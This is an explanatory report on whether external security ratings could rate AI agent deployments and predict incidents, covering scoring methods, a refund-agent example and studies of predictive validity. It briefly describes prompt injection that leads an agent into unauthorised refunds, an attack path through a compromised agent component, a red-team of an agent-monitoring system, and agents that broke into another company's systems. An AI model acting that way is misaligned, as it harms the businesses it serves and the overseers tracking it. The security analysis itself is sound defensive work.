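# Would External Security Ratings of AI Agent Deployments Predict Real Incidents?

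## How external security ratings work and what an agent rating would rate

An external security rating is a score for an organisation's computer security that a rating firm bases on data it can gather without the organisation's cooperation. The firm observes the part of the organisation's network exposed to the public internet and infers from it how well the organisation looks after the rest. It does not log in to the organisation's systems, send a questionnaire or try to break in. The closest comparison is the consumer credit score, where missed payments serve as a warning of default. Bitsight, a Boston firm that dates the business to 2011, and SecurityScorecard, a New York competitor founded in 2013, both update their scores daily. Bitsight covers hundreds of thousands of organisations and SecurityScorecard more than 12 million.

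AI agents, a newer concern, are software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other programs, for example by looking up a record, sending an email or moving money. Sometimes this leads to an incident, an event in which a system causes or suffers unauthorised access, data loss, damage or another harm. Anyone who buys from, insures or supervises organisations that run agents could use a score that costs little, covers all of those organisations and doesn't require their permission. The method for such a score would come from the company ratings.

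### From internet scan to score

A rating firm starts by cataloguing what it can find on the internet. It collects some data through sinkholes, servers that take over an address which malicious software contacts for orders, so that infected machines contact the rating firm instead of the criminals. It collects other data with a scanner, which contacts an address and records which ports respond (a port is a numbered entry point for one service, such as web pages or remote log-in) and which software version the server reports. Bitsight (2026) says it uses over 100 data sources and rules out penetration testing, the practice of attacking a system to see whether it can be breached. In *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology*, Sohval (2025), SecurityScorecard's vice president for data science, explains that the company scans every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two numbering systems,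 and adds about 40 outside data feeds.

Raters must work out which addresses, domains and services belong to which organisation before they can use a finding such as an open port. This step is called asset attribution. Firms combine data from the registries that record who holds each block of addresses, the domain name system that links names to addresses, and the names on security certificates. Bitsight's map of an organisation consists mainly of addresses and domains that the organisation owns exclusively. SecurityScorecard gives each data source a confidence level and matches a domain to an address when the combined confidence is high enough. Some matches are wrong because cloud providers can reassign an address within hours. According to *Scoring the Unscorables* (2025), millions of organisations have no identifiable addresses of their own to match.

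Next comes measurement. Each firm sorts its checks into groups, which Bitsight calls risk vectors, and most of them are mundane:

- Patching: how many machines run software with publicly known critical flaws, and how long they stay that way.
- Open ports: which services, such as databases or remote log-in, accept connections from anyone at all.
- Certificates and encryption: whether the files that prove a server's identity are valid, and whether the server still accepts outdated encryption.
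- Email settings: whether the organisation publishes the records (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that let other mail servers recognise forged messages in its name.
- Signs of infection: machines that contact a botnet, which is a network of hijacked computers, or that send spam or host malicious software.

An infected machine shows that a defence has already failed, while the other items are mostly evidence of habits. An expired certificate on a forgotten server rarely lets an attacker in, but an organisation that forgets its certificates may also neglect things that external scans can't detect. Bitsight makes the same distinction when it describes its rating as a measure of security performance, which changes slowly, rather than exposure, which can change in an afternoon. Much of the case for external ratings depends on inferring an organisation's hidden security habits from those that outsiders can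 observe.

The firm then weights the results. In Bitsight's current scheme, signs of infection make up 26 per cent of the rating, employees' use of file-sharing networks 2.5 per cent, and a category called diligence the remaining 71.5 per cent. The heaviest item within diligence is the handling of critical software flaws, at 20 per cent of the whole rating. Encryption settings count for 15 per cent, certificates and open ports for 10 each, and each of the email records Bitsight checks for about 1. These weights change over time. *Bitsight's Ratings Algorithm Update for 2026 Makes Risk Vectors More Impactful* (Al Rashid, Hadjinicolaou and Yang, 2026) describes a change in July 2026 that replaced the old patching measure, which mostly tracked how long a company took to fix a flaw, with one that gives much more credit for fixing severe flaws fast.

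Bitsight first adjusts each result for the organisation's size, because two botnet infections suggest poor security at a company of two people but fairly good security at a company of 100,000. It then ranks the organisation against all the others it rates. On each risk vector, the top 10 per cent get an A, the rest of the top 30 per cent a B, the rest of the top 60 per cent a C, the next 20 per cent a D and the bottom 20 per cent an F. Bitsight multiplies these results by their weights, adds them up and scales the sum to a range from 250 (worst) to 900 (best), of which it currently uses 300 to 820. It rounds the rating down to the nearest ten so that customers do not read meaning into a difference of a point or two. A serious public breach lowers the rating further, but the effect shrinks over time.

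SecurityScorecard reaches its grade by a slightly different route. For each type of issue it calculates a value *z*, which is 0 if the organisation has no such issue and 1 if it has exactly as many as the average organisation with the same number of internet-facing assets. It multiplies each *z* by a weight *w* and adds the products:

raw total = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

A machine-learning model sets the weights according to how strongly each issue correlates with breaches. Further scaling produces a score out of 100 and a letter grade: A for 90 and above, B for 80 to 89, C for 70 to 79, D for 60 to 69, and F below 60. A disclosed breach lowers the score by 10 per cent, and the penalty shrinks to zero over 30 days.

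Both firms grade organisations relative to one another. An A from Bitsight on a risk vector means that the organisation does better than nine in ten others, though all of them may be doing badly. Bitsight chose percentiles so that ratings would stay steady when a new family of malware infects machines everywhere. As a result, the ratings cannot show a general rise in danger. That may be tolerable for company networks, which change slowly, but it would be a more serious defect for AI agents, whose abilities and uses shift within months.

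A scanner outside the network also generally cannot see how the inside is set up, or whether a second safeguard makes up for a visible weakness. Sohval accepts that SecurityScorecard's score will probably be too low in such cases and invites companies to send in evidence. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) adds that commercial ratings use no internal logs or information about which systems matter most to the business, and that outsiders cannot trace a score back to its evidence because the methods are proprietary. Some checks also do not apply to every company. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that does not use a given mail security mechanism cannot pass or fail the tests of it, so two companies may get similar-looking scores from different sets of checks.

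People buy ratings mostly to monitor other companies. A typical customer has hundreds of suppliers and no time to audit them, so it sets a minimum score for new suppliers and an alert for when an existing supplier's score drops. Forrester's *Cyber Risk Ratings Fade Out; Actionable Intelligence Takes The Spotlight* (2026) reports that many of the customers interviewed already use ratings this way, and far less to monitor their own networks. Insurers use ratings to decide whom to cover and at what price. Regulation adds to demand. Hanad and colleagues note that the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act obliges financial firms to continuously monitor the risk from their technology suppliers.

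### A refund agent, taken apart

In an invented but ordinary example, an online shoe shop with 60 employees has put a customer-service agent on its website. The agent can read orders and issue refunds. A customer has just written that a pair of boots arrived with a split sole.

The central component is the model, which the shop rents from an AI company. The instructions are a page of plain English telling the model to be polite, ask for an order number and refund damaged goods within 60 days of purchase. The software sends the model these instructions with the customer's message. The model outputs a request to look up the order, and ordinary code runs the lookup and returns the result. The model then outputs a request for a refund of €89, and the payment system pays it. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents, describes the general pattern as a loop in which the system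 plans, selects a tool, runs it, updates the state and repeats until it has met the goal, used up its budget or refused.

The lookup and the refund are the agent's tools, and permissions determine what each can do. The lookup might open only the logged-in customer's orders, or every order in the database. The refund might go only to the card used for the purchase, or to any card. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, how far it can decide for itself how to act. A €100 limit on refunds shrinks the shop agent's action-space, while requiring an employee to approve each refund reduces its autonomy.

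Such a limit is also more reliable in the shop's payment code than in the model's instructions. A clever customer may get round an instruction to "never refund more than €100", but the payment code enforces the limit whatever the model outputs. IMDA recommends enforcing human approval in the surrounding system where possible, because a model may stop following a rule in its prompt or an attacker may bypass the rule.

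The agent needs a secret key to use the payment system. A thief who copies the key can issue refunds in the agent's name without ever talking to the agent, so careful wording in the agent's instructions won't stop the thief. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from four other countries, warns in particular about keys that never change and keys that several agents share.

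The agent also reads customers' messages, delivery notes, photographs and perhaps stored conversations. Much of this material comes from strangers, and an attacker can hide commands in it, such as "the customer is entitled to a refund on all previous orders". This is called prompt injection. Dehghantanha advises treating the model as an untrusted source of code, whose every output other software must check before anything runs.

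A deployment also includes hosting and monitoring. The agent may run on the shop's own server, in a rented cloud or on the vendor's platform. Somebody may review its refund log every morning, or nobody may have opened the log since the launch. In the May 2026 version of its framework, IMDA added controls and logging to the core components of an agent, alongside the model and its tools. The addition makes sense because the same model poses a different risk with them than without them.

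A scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate shows how the layers combine. An organisation runs an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and retrieves account information. It adds a third-party scheduling component with little review and grants broad access once, at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on its original authorisation, the attacker can reach functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then move to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack relies on an unvetted component, a stale permission and a lack of isolation between agents, and does not require a bad model.

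### Product, deployment or organisation

A rater could grade the agent product that a supplier sells, the shoe shop's deployment of it, or the shop as a company. These are easy to confuse, and a grade for one can be badly misleading about another.

Grading the product takes the least testing, because a tester attacks it once with thousands of hostile messages and every customer of the supplier can read the result. But suppose a sports retailer buys the same product, gives it a key that can refund any order to any card, and doesn't require human approval. Its agent has the same product grade as the shoe shop's. A successful prompt injection costs the shoe shop at most €100 a time, and only if an employee approves the refund, but it could cost the sports retailer everything in the account. The product grade is still somewhat informative, because a model that resists manipulation is better for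 either shop, but it leaves out the settings that determine how much a shop can lose.

The refund goes missing in the deployment, so a grade for the deployment would be the most useful. It is also the hardest to produce without help, because permission settings, approval rules and logs are inside evidence, meaning information that requires the rated party's cooperation. Deployments also change without notice. If the supplier changes the model overnight, the shoe shop is running a different deployment the next morning and may not know it.

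Bitsight and SecurityScorecard already rate organisations as a whole. An organisation's rating would help assess its agents if companies that keep their certificates and patches in order also tightly control their agents. That is plausible where one security team manages both, but less so where the marketing department bought the agent without the security team's knowledge. A single company-wide rating also doesn't distinguish between a company's agents, and a large company may have hundreds.

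Agents also make it harder to attribute a weakness to the right company. If the shoe shop's agent runs on the supplier's servers, a map built from addresses and domains that belong only to the shop will miss it. A weakness there would count against the supplier or against no one. Scores for AI agents already exist, and buyers should check what each one measures.

The choice also changes what counts as one incident. If an attacker breaks into the supplier's platform and drains refunds from 300 shops, that is one incident for the product and 300 for the deployments. A product score and a deployment score could both have "predicted" the attack, but the evidence for the deployment score would look 300 times as large, even though it came from the same single attack.

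### What it means for a rating to predict

Predictive validity is how closely a score is related to later incidents. Both rating firms cut a company's score after a disclosed breach, so anyone who compares today's scores with last year's breaches will find a connection that those cuts created. A fair test compares scores with incidents that happen after the scores are recorded.

Imagine that a rater grades 1,000 agent deployments on 1 January and counts incidents until the end of December. The figures are invented.

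| Grade on 1 January | Incident during the year | No incident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| High | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| All | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all rated parties that have an incident in the period, here 20 in 1,000, or 2 per cent. The rate is 12 in 200, or 6 per cent, among low-graded deployments and 8 in 800, or 1 per cent, among high-graded ones. The relative risk is the first of these two rates divided by the second, which is 6.

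Rating firms like to advertise relative risk, which depends heavily on which groups they compare. If a firm splits the 800 high-graded deployments into a middle group of 400 with six incidents and a top group of 400 with two, the top group's rate is 0.5 per cent. The relative risk of bottom against top then rises from 6 to 12, although the bottom group is no riskier than before.

The true positive rate is the share of incidents that occurred in deployments already graded low: 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of incident-free deployments that got a low grade: 188 of 980, or about 19 per cent. A stricter rater who gives more low grades will usually raise both rates. Readers often confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a deployment graded low has no incident, which in the table is 188 in 200, or 94 per cent. Because incidents are rare, a rating can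 have a relative risk of 6 even when nearly all the deployments it grades low have no incident.

How useful a grade is depends heavily on how rare incidents are. If the base rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent while the true and false positive rates stay the same, the advertised relative risk stays a little above 6, but the chance of an incident in a low-graded deployment drops from 6 in 100 to about 6 in 1,000. A buyer who rejected every low-graded supplier would then turn away more than 150 suppliers that would have had no incident for each incident avoided.

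A forecast is well calibrated if incidents happen about as often as it predicts. For example, about 6 per cent of the parties given a 6 per cent chance of an incident should go on to have one. A rater can rank deployments correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If it doubled every probability, the order would still be right, but an insurer who set prices by those probabilities would charge far too much. Letter grades and percentile-based scores don't include a probability, so someone has to work one out by counting incidents among the parties that received each grade, and count again whenever the base rate changes.

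## Three views on rating AI agents from outside

Security chiefs are split over company ratings. Forrester's *Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Are Here To Stay* reports that the firm meets about as many promoters as detractors among its customers. There are three camps on rating AI agents. People in the first argue that outside data already predict losses and that raters should extend them to agents, a case that rests mostly on premises from the rating firms. Those in the second also want to vet agents, but with evidence from inside the organisation. Sceptics, the third camp, doubt that anyone knows what the existing ratings measure. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from company networks, so applying it to agents requires a further inference.

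### The case for extending the ratings

The argument for outside ratings begins with the problems of asking companies about their own security. In *Risky Business*, Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) object that audits and questionnaires are hard to quantify, lack objectivity and may miss current threats. Their study used Bitsight's data, and one of them worked for Bitsight. The problems can be worse in practice, as Woods and Moore found when they interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market for *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* Brokers often pushed underwriters to assess large clients in meetings instead of on forms, some questions went unanswered, and one underwriter suggested that a company could buy cover without naming the suppliers it depended on.

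A scan avoids most of this. The rating firm measures a company that never answers email just as it measures one with a large compliance department, and it can repeat the measurement the next day at little cost. But a scan gives a narrower view. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Woods's co-written review of 18 studies, describes a choice between good data about part of a network, which scans provide, and poor data about all of it, which questionnaires provide.

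Defenders of ratings reply that scans cover the right part, because attackers also start from the outside. The same review offers some support for this view. Its strongest predictor of incidents was the attack surface, meaning everything an attacker can reach, followed by patching speed. Scanners can measure much of both. However, the reviewers warn that researchers have mostly studied what they could easily measure, so internal controls may feature less in the results only because researchers rarely tested them.

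In *Should Security Ratings Require Independent Verification?*, Bitsight argues that without proof that it correlates with breaches, "a rating is just a number". It adds that the proof should come from outsiders, because a firm's validation of its own scores isn't independent. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, and Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, have both linked Bitsight's data to incidents or claims. Yet Bitsight also maintains that its ratings are "not designed to be predictive" and only indicate how likely a breach is. That distinction is hard to maintain, since an insurer that charges a company more because a breach is likelier is making a prediction.

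Bitsight concedes that false positives are a problem for the whole industry, and it offers free reports, a right of appeal and an ombudsman. In its *A response to Security Ratings*, the writer recalls a similar error in credit reporting. For more than 20 years, two credit bureaus listed a credit card opened long before the writer was born, because father and child shared a name. Lenders kept using credit scores despite such mix-ups, and on this view buyers can keep using security ratings too, provided that errors are rare enough and companies can correct them.

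The work described so far does not cover agents, but Edwards and colleagues claim that researchers can easily apply their method to other data. They measured features of organisations from outside and looked for correlations with infections. A rater of agents might record which companies leave an agent's server open to strangers or leak its keys, and then count later incidents. The rater might also use visible habits as a guide to hidden ones, as company ratings do.

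The most persuasive version of the claim is that a score that sorts suppliers only slightly better than chance could be worth having, if the buyer uses it only to decide whom to question. A buyer with 400 suppliers won't send an auditor to a shoe shop with 60 employees, so the realistic alternative to a crude score may be no information at all. But an agent score might not sort even that well. By Bitsight's own standard, it is just a number until it has been tested, and good results for company networks can't replace a test on agents.

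### The case for looking inside

Hinton (2026) reports in *The Most Confident Firms Reported The Most AI Agent Incidents* that Greg Nelson, chief executive of RSA, which sells identity-security products, told underwriters to "ask for evidence instead of ratings". He was referring to the ratings that companies give their own controls on insurance forms, after an RSA survey in which the most confident companies reported the most agent incidents. Nelson and Bitsight therefore agree that self-assessment is a poor guide, but they differ over what should replace it.

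Nelson asks for five kinds of evidence, and at the shoe shop they would look roughly like this:

- an inventory of agents that names the employee responsible for the refund agent, with that employee's recent confirmation;
- logs from a drill in which the shop cut off the agent's access, ideally in under an hour;
- a record of what the agent did;
- proof that a named person approved each high-impact refund, using a log-in that a fake website can't capture;
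- proof that the agent's permissions cover refunds and nothing else.

This camp's core premise is that an agent's danger depends on what it is allowed to do, what it actually does and how fast people can stop it. A scanner on the public internet would find none of these, yet they determine much of the damage a successful attack could do.

This view also assumes that a control that exists on paper may offer little protection. The evidence comes from company networks. Among the studies in Woods's review, one by Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at log-in, cut the risk to individual accounts by 99 per cent. But when Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. The reviewers suggest uneven roll-out as one explanation and conclude that how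 a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. If the same is true of agents, a timed drill is better evidence than a ticked box or a scan that detects the product but not its settings.

The argument is stronger because agents change so quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. Insurers usually offer limited cover at first, then use several years of claims to set better prices. With agents, those claims would come from systems that hardly anyone still runs. The paper proposes that insurers instead test the agents themselves by attacking them, disrupting the systems around them and measuring how they perform. Insurers would then use the scores in place of the missing claims history, alongside standards and audits, to help set prices.

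These authors object to scoring agents from a distance, not to scoring itself. They even propose a rating schedule for agents, modelled on the one American insurers use to grade fire protection. They also have an interest in the outcome, as Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells standards and insurance for agents.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, calling for independent evaluators to work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with the access of an employee. It argues that without this access, outsiders can't meaningfully check how a company monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it places on them, or whether its models behave as intended throughout their development. Nuclear regulators and bank examiners already work on site. In March 2026 a staff member of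 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Even with access, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced obstacles when they spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. That may be proportionate for a handful of AI developers, but nobody will do it for a business like the shoe shop.

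The case for inside evidence is strong for explaining what causes or limits losses, but weaker for predicting incidents. A refund limit, for example, clearly caps a loss, even without statistics. But a buyer who wants to predict which of 400 suppliers will have an incident next year needs to know whether suppliers with better logs and inventories have fewer incidents. Inside evidence must be shown to predict incidents, just as a scan must, and it costs far more to collect.

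### The case against trusting the number

Woods and Böhme (2021) make the most careful sceptical argument in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, a review of research on cyber losses. They treat an organisation's security as a latent factor, which researchers cannot measure directly and must infer from indicators such as how quickly the organisation installs updates. Harm also depends on threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much there is to attack). An indicator can therefore correlate with harm, positively or negatively, for reasons unrelated to security.

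Woods and Böhme show that simple correlations can make security measures look harmful, with more security spending or more updating associated with more break-ins. Invented figures for 2,000 companies illustrate how this can happen.

| Companies | Number | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large, fast patching | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Large, slow patching | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| Small, fast patching | 200 | 2 | 1% |
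| Small, slow patching | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All fast patching | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |
| All slow patching | 1,000 | 56 | 5.6% |

Slow patching doubles the incident rate among both large and small companies. Yet fast patchers look worse in the totals, because most of them are large and large companies have more incidents. The same error can also make an indicator look more predictive than it is. Suppose that 800 of the large companies patched slowly and 800 of the small ones patched fast, with the four rates unchanged. Slow patchers would then have a relative risk of almost 6 in the totals, although it is 2 within each group, and a rating firm could advertise the higher figure in good faith.

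The timing of security spending can mislead in a similar way. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a study of Israeli firms, notes that many firms buy defences after an attack, so data from a single point in time shows high spending alongside past incidents.

Woods and Böhme, whose review critics of ratings often cite, find that security indicators do help explain which organisations suffer break-ins once a study accounts for threat and exposure, especially when the study combines several indicators, as a rating does. As Hanad and colleagues accurately summarise the review, observable signals can be useful, but their link to cyber risk is indirect and depends heavily on how the measurement is designed. They add that when other researchers compared several commercial scores, the vendors often disagreed about the same organisations, which makes it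 unclear what each score measures.

A company with 10,000 agents has more chances of an incident than a company with ten, and probably more agents that a scanner can find. A score that only counted visible agents might therefore pass a naive test of whether it predicts incidents, even though it wouldn't measure how well either company controls its agents.

Commercial critics are much less careful. In *Security Ratings Are a Dangerous Fantasy*, the security company Palo Alto Networks asserts without qualification that ratings "do not predict breaches" and make nobody safer. It also sells Cortex Xpanse, a tool companies use to map their own exposure to the internet, so it competes with ratings firms for some of the same budgets. Its claim about prediction is hard to reconcile with the findings on attack surface and patching in Woods's later review.

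The worry about false confidence is stronger, because it applies even to a score with some predictive power. *Know your cyber blind spots* (Harner, Beck and Fleisher, 2020), a paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, warns that common models of loss frequency and size can leave an organisation with a false sense that it understands its risk. The paper's warning is about loss models, not ratings, but a security grade can encourage the same mistake. A manager who sees a B may stop asking what the supplier's agent is allowed to do. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for fair and accurate security ratings*, which the industry treats as its code of conduct, accept that ratings can be "inaccurate, irrelevant or incomplete".

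Woods and Moore also worry that once people adopt a score, companies will work on whatever a scanner can see and neglect more effective controls. They point to reputation risk, where outside agencies set measures that organisations could not challenge and gradually took on as their own goals. With security scores, private firms with their own commercial incentives would choose the measures.

### Where the views part

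Five disagreements separate the camps, and evidence could narrow each of them.

1. **Do company ratings predict anything beyond size?** Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted claims better than any security measure. In a study of web-hosting companies that Woods's review cites, the number of addresses and domains explained 71 per cent of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators added only 3 points. Rating firms answer that they adjust for size. The telling comparison is between companies of similar size and industry with different scores.

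2. **Are the causes of agent incidents visible from outside?** Supporters of external ratings don't need to see the cause itself, only something that reliably accompanies it. Their case fails if companies with tidy networks give their agents dangerous permissions about as often as companies with untidy ones.

3. **Do incident data suffice for a test?** A rater needs enough later incidents, under one definition, to tell a useful score from a worthless one. That is difficult even for ordinary cyber attacks: the summary of Woods's research project in CORDIS's *Quantifying cyber risk*, on the European Commission's research website, complains that estimates leave out some incidents, such as ransomware, and rarely include the cost. For agents, Trout and colleagues expect the data to go out of date almost as fast as insurers collect them.

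4. **Does a score survive being used?** In SecurityScorecard's *6 myths about cybersecurity ratings and 1 truth*, the firm quotes Phil Venables, Google Cloud's security chief, who observes that most organisations put time and effort into managing any rating they receive. If the cheapest way to a better grade is faster patching, that effort reduces risk. If it is to hide an agent from the scanner, the grade gets better and the agent stays as it was. Inventories and approval records can be dressed up as well.

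5. **How accurate does each use need the score to be?** A buyer choosing which ten suppliers to telephone first can live with many false alarms, because each costs a phone call. An insurer who turns the same score into a price needs probabilities that hold up in the claims, and a supervisor who penalises a company for a low grade needs to be right about that company.

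## What academic studies of external ratings found

Academics have studied whether external measurements of company networks are linked to break-ins since at least 2015. Most studies find a link, but the strongest results come from the least rigorous comparisons, and the link looks much weaker once researchers account for company size and industry. None of these studies cover AI agents.

### Forecasting attacks from 258 measurements

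In 2015, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast which organisations would suffer a cyber attack without asking any of them for help. They gathered 258 measurements, or features, of each network:

- Five signs of mismanagement, such as the share of web certificates that browsers don't trust, and the share of addresses with an open resolver (a name server that answers anyone, which attackers can use to flood other networks).
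- 180 daily counts, which record for each of 60 days how many of the network's addresses were on blacklists for spam, for phishing and for scanning other networks.
- 72 summaries of those counts, such as how long a bad spell lasted and how often bad spells came back.
- The number of addresses the organisation held.

The study took its outcome data from three public collections of incident reports from August 2013 to December 2014. It included cyber attacks on named victims and excluded stolen equipment and deliberate misuse by insiders. This left more than 1,000 reports, many of them about defaced or overloaded websites rather than stolen data.

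Liu and colleagues used a random forest, a classifier that combines the outputs of many decision trees, each trained on a random part of the data, into a probability. They trained it on the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half, using blacklist data from the two months before each attack. The test was therefore a real forecast. Machine-learning researchers often split their data at random, which here could have meant training the classifier on attacks from the autumn and testing it on attacks from the spring.

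At one setting, the classifier flagged 90 per cent of the later victims and 10 per cent of the organisations with no reported incident. A stricter setting flagged 80 and 5 per cent, and the best result on the combined reports was 88 and 4 per cent. On the largest collection, forecasts up to a year ahead were about as accurate as forecasts one month ahead. The choice of algorithm made a large difference. On the same collection, a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, flagged 70 per cent of the victims and 25 per cent of the other organisations.

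The forest's importance scores for the groups of features add up to 1. Mismanagement scored highest at 0.32, followed by the daily blacklist counts at 0.30, the 60-day summaries at 0.26, size at 0.10 and summaries of the last 14 days at 0.02. Untrusted certificates alone scored 0.15. The authors think this may be because most of the incidents were web-page breaches, and bad certificates are a sign of a badly run website. If they're right, certificates may be much worse at predicting attacks that start with a stolen password.

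An importance score measures what a feature adds once the classifier has all the others, so these scores don't show that a rating could use configuration checks alone. When Liu and colleagues trained the classifier on one group of features at a time, the mismanagement features, which are five checks of how well an organisation configures its systems, did worst. Even size, a count of the organisation's internet addresses, was a better predictor.

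Of the groups of inputs tested alone, the 72 summaries predicted best. Among these summaries, the length and frequency of bad spells were about twice as important as their severity. The authors suspect this is because length and frequency reflect how quickly an organisation's people respond to trouble, which changes more slowly than the threats do. This is the paper's best evidence that outsiders can detect security habits.

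### Whose network was it?

One of the incidents was the defacement of the official website of Mansfield, Ohio. The site's address belonged to Linode, a cloud hosting company, and Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which other Linode addresses were related to the city. They therefore labelled Linode's entire network as the victim, so spam from any other Linode customer counted as evidence about Mansfield. They knew this was crude, but without such cases they would have had too few incidents to study.

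Registry records cause the opposite error with big companies, which tend to hold addresses under several owner names. The study treats each name as a separate organisation, so when a neglected subsidiary is breached, the rest of the company can be recorded as not breached.

Attribution mistakes usually make a forecast look less accurate, but some of these may have made it look more accurate. The comparison group was drawn at random from 2.9 million sets of addresses, so it presumably contained mostly small, quiet networks. A hosting company is large, and at any given moment some of its customers are probably on a spam blacklist. A classifier that had only learned to tell big, busy networks from small, quiet ones would have done well on this test, and that distinction doesn't require a security rating.

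The paper also covers the five top data breaches of 2014. It reports that a threshold of 0.85 catches four of them and narrowly misses the retailer Target, which scored 0.84. Home Depot, one of the four, scored 0.85. The plot has no score labeled JP Morgan Chase, another of the four, but it shows 0.92 for Online Tech, a hosting service that the bank used. It isn't clear whether that counts as a success in rating the bank or its supplier.

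*Scoring the Unscorables*, a later paper by three of the same researchers, tries to avoid address mapping. Its method is to crawl an organisation's website and record which technologies it uses, which also works for small organisations that address scans miss. The paper reports a strong relationship between these technology signatures and security. It also finds that ransomware victims differ in important ways from breach victims in general, which is a problem for firms that sell one score for all kinds of attack.

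A later study of 785 organisations tried to fix both the mapping and the comparison group. The researchers mapped each organisation with the reconnaissance tools that attackers use. They compared 200 organisations that had a reported incident with three groups of 200 that had none. These groups came from a list of 500 innovative cybersecurity companies, the names on a random batch of web certificates, and a random batch of internet addresses. The researchers extracted 1,386 features from each machine but left out blacklists, which depend on outsiders to report malicious addresses. Their model classified 73 per cent of organisations correctly on average, with a false positive rate of 25 per cent.

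That is much worse than 90 and 10, and the paper attributes the gap to the missing blacklists. It is indeed easier to forecast trouble for a network that is already sending out malicious traffic. But the comparison group also affected accuracy. Victims' machines were harder to tell apart from those of cybersecurity companies than from those in the two random batches, because size had been an important clue with the random batches. In part of the analysis, larger organisations were more likely to be victims in the comparison with cybersecurity companies but less likely in the comparisons with the random batches. A rating's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the non-victims were.

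Some non-victims are also victims whose breaches never became public. Liu and colleagues believe that incidents are vastly under-reported, since a breach usually becomes public only when an outsider notices it or the law requires disclosure. They ran two tests with falsified labels. In the first, they moved some real victims into the non-victim group to imitate unreported breaches. The results didn't change, because each training run draws only about 1,000 non-victims from nearly 3 million. If 100 victims were hidden in that group, the sample would include far fewer than one of them on average. In the second test, they relabelled 20 per cent of the non-victims as victims, and the true positive rate fell slightly.

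The first test is reassuring if breaches go unreported at random, but they probably don't. If hospitals must report breaches and small shops needn't, the training and test data share the same bias, and a classifier can do well by learning which kinds of organisation report breaches. Neither test covers organisations that tidy up what a scanner can see to look safer.

### Ninety victims and 990 others

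Suppose someone runs the 2015 classifier on 10,000 organisations, of which 100 (1 per cent) will suffer a breach in the coming year. At the setting that catches 90 per cent of victims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other organisations, it flags 90 of the 100 victims and 990 of the 9,900 others. Of the 1,080 flagged organisations, 90 (8.3 per cent) go on to suffer a breach, so eleven in every twelve warnings are false alarms.

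The same sum for the other results:

| Classifier | Victims flagged, of 100 | Others flagged, of 9,900 | Victims as a share of all flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, 90% and 10% | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, 80% and 5% | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| Liu and colleagues, 88% and 4% | 88 | 396 | 18.2% |
| Study of 785 organisations, about 71% and 25% | 71 | 2,475 | 2.8% |

(The 71 per cent in the last row is the true positive rate that goes with 73 per cent accuracy and 25 per cent false positives if victims and non-victims are equally numerous.)

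One per cent is a realistic base rate. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) covers 38,345 companies in health care, retail, and oil and gas. In each of the three years studied, between 1.00 and 1.55 per cent of them had a documented breach. The rate in the 2015 data was far lower, with roughly 1,000 known victims and nearly 3 million other networks. The setting that catches 90 per cent of victims and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other networks would flag about 290,000 of these networks, including about 900 known victims.

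The classifier is still useful. Of the 8,920 organisations it doesn't flag in the example, only 10 suffer a breach, or about 0.1 per cent, so flagged organisations are about 74 times as likely to suffer one. By calling only the 1,080 flagged suppliers, a buyer would reach 90 per cent of those that will have a breach, with 11 per cent of the calls needed to reach every supplier. Dropping all the flagged suppliers would mean losing 11 harmless ones for each one that would have had a breach.

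The headline accuracy of 90 per cent doesn't help in choosing between those buyers. Liu and colleagues point out that, on their data, a classifier that called every organisation safe would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would identify none of the organisations that had incidents.

### Infections in place of breaches

Edwards and colleagues used botnet infections as their outcome because breaches are rare and often secret, whereas outsiders can count infected machines. They had 3.2 billion measurements of 36,982 organisations from 2015. They matched addresses to organisations more carefully than most studies do, with one researcher mapping each organisation's addresses by hand and another checking the map. For each organisation, they divided the number of infection days by the number of employees. One address infected for a week counts as seven infection days.

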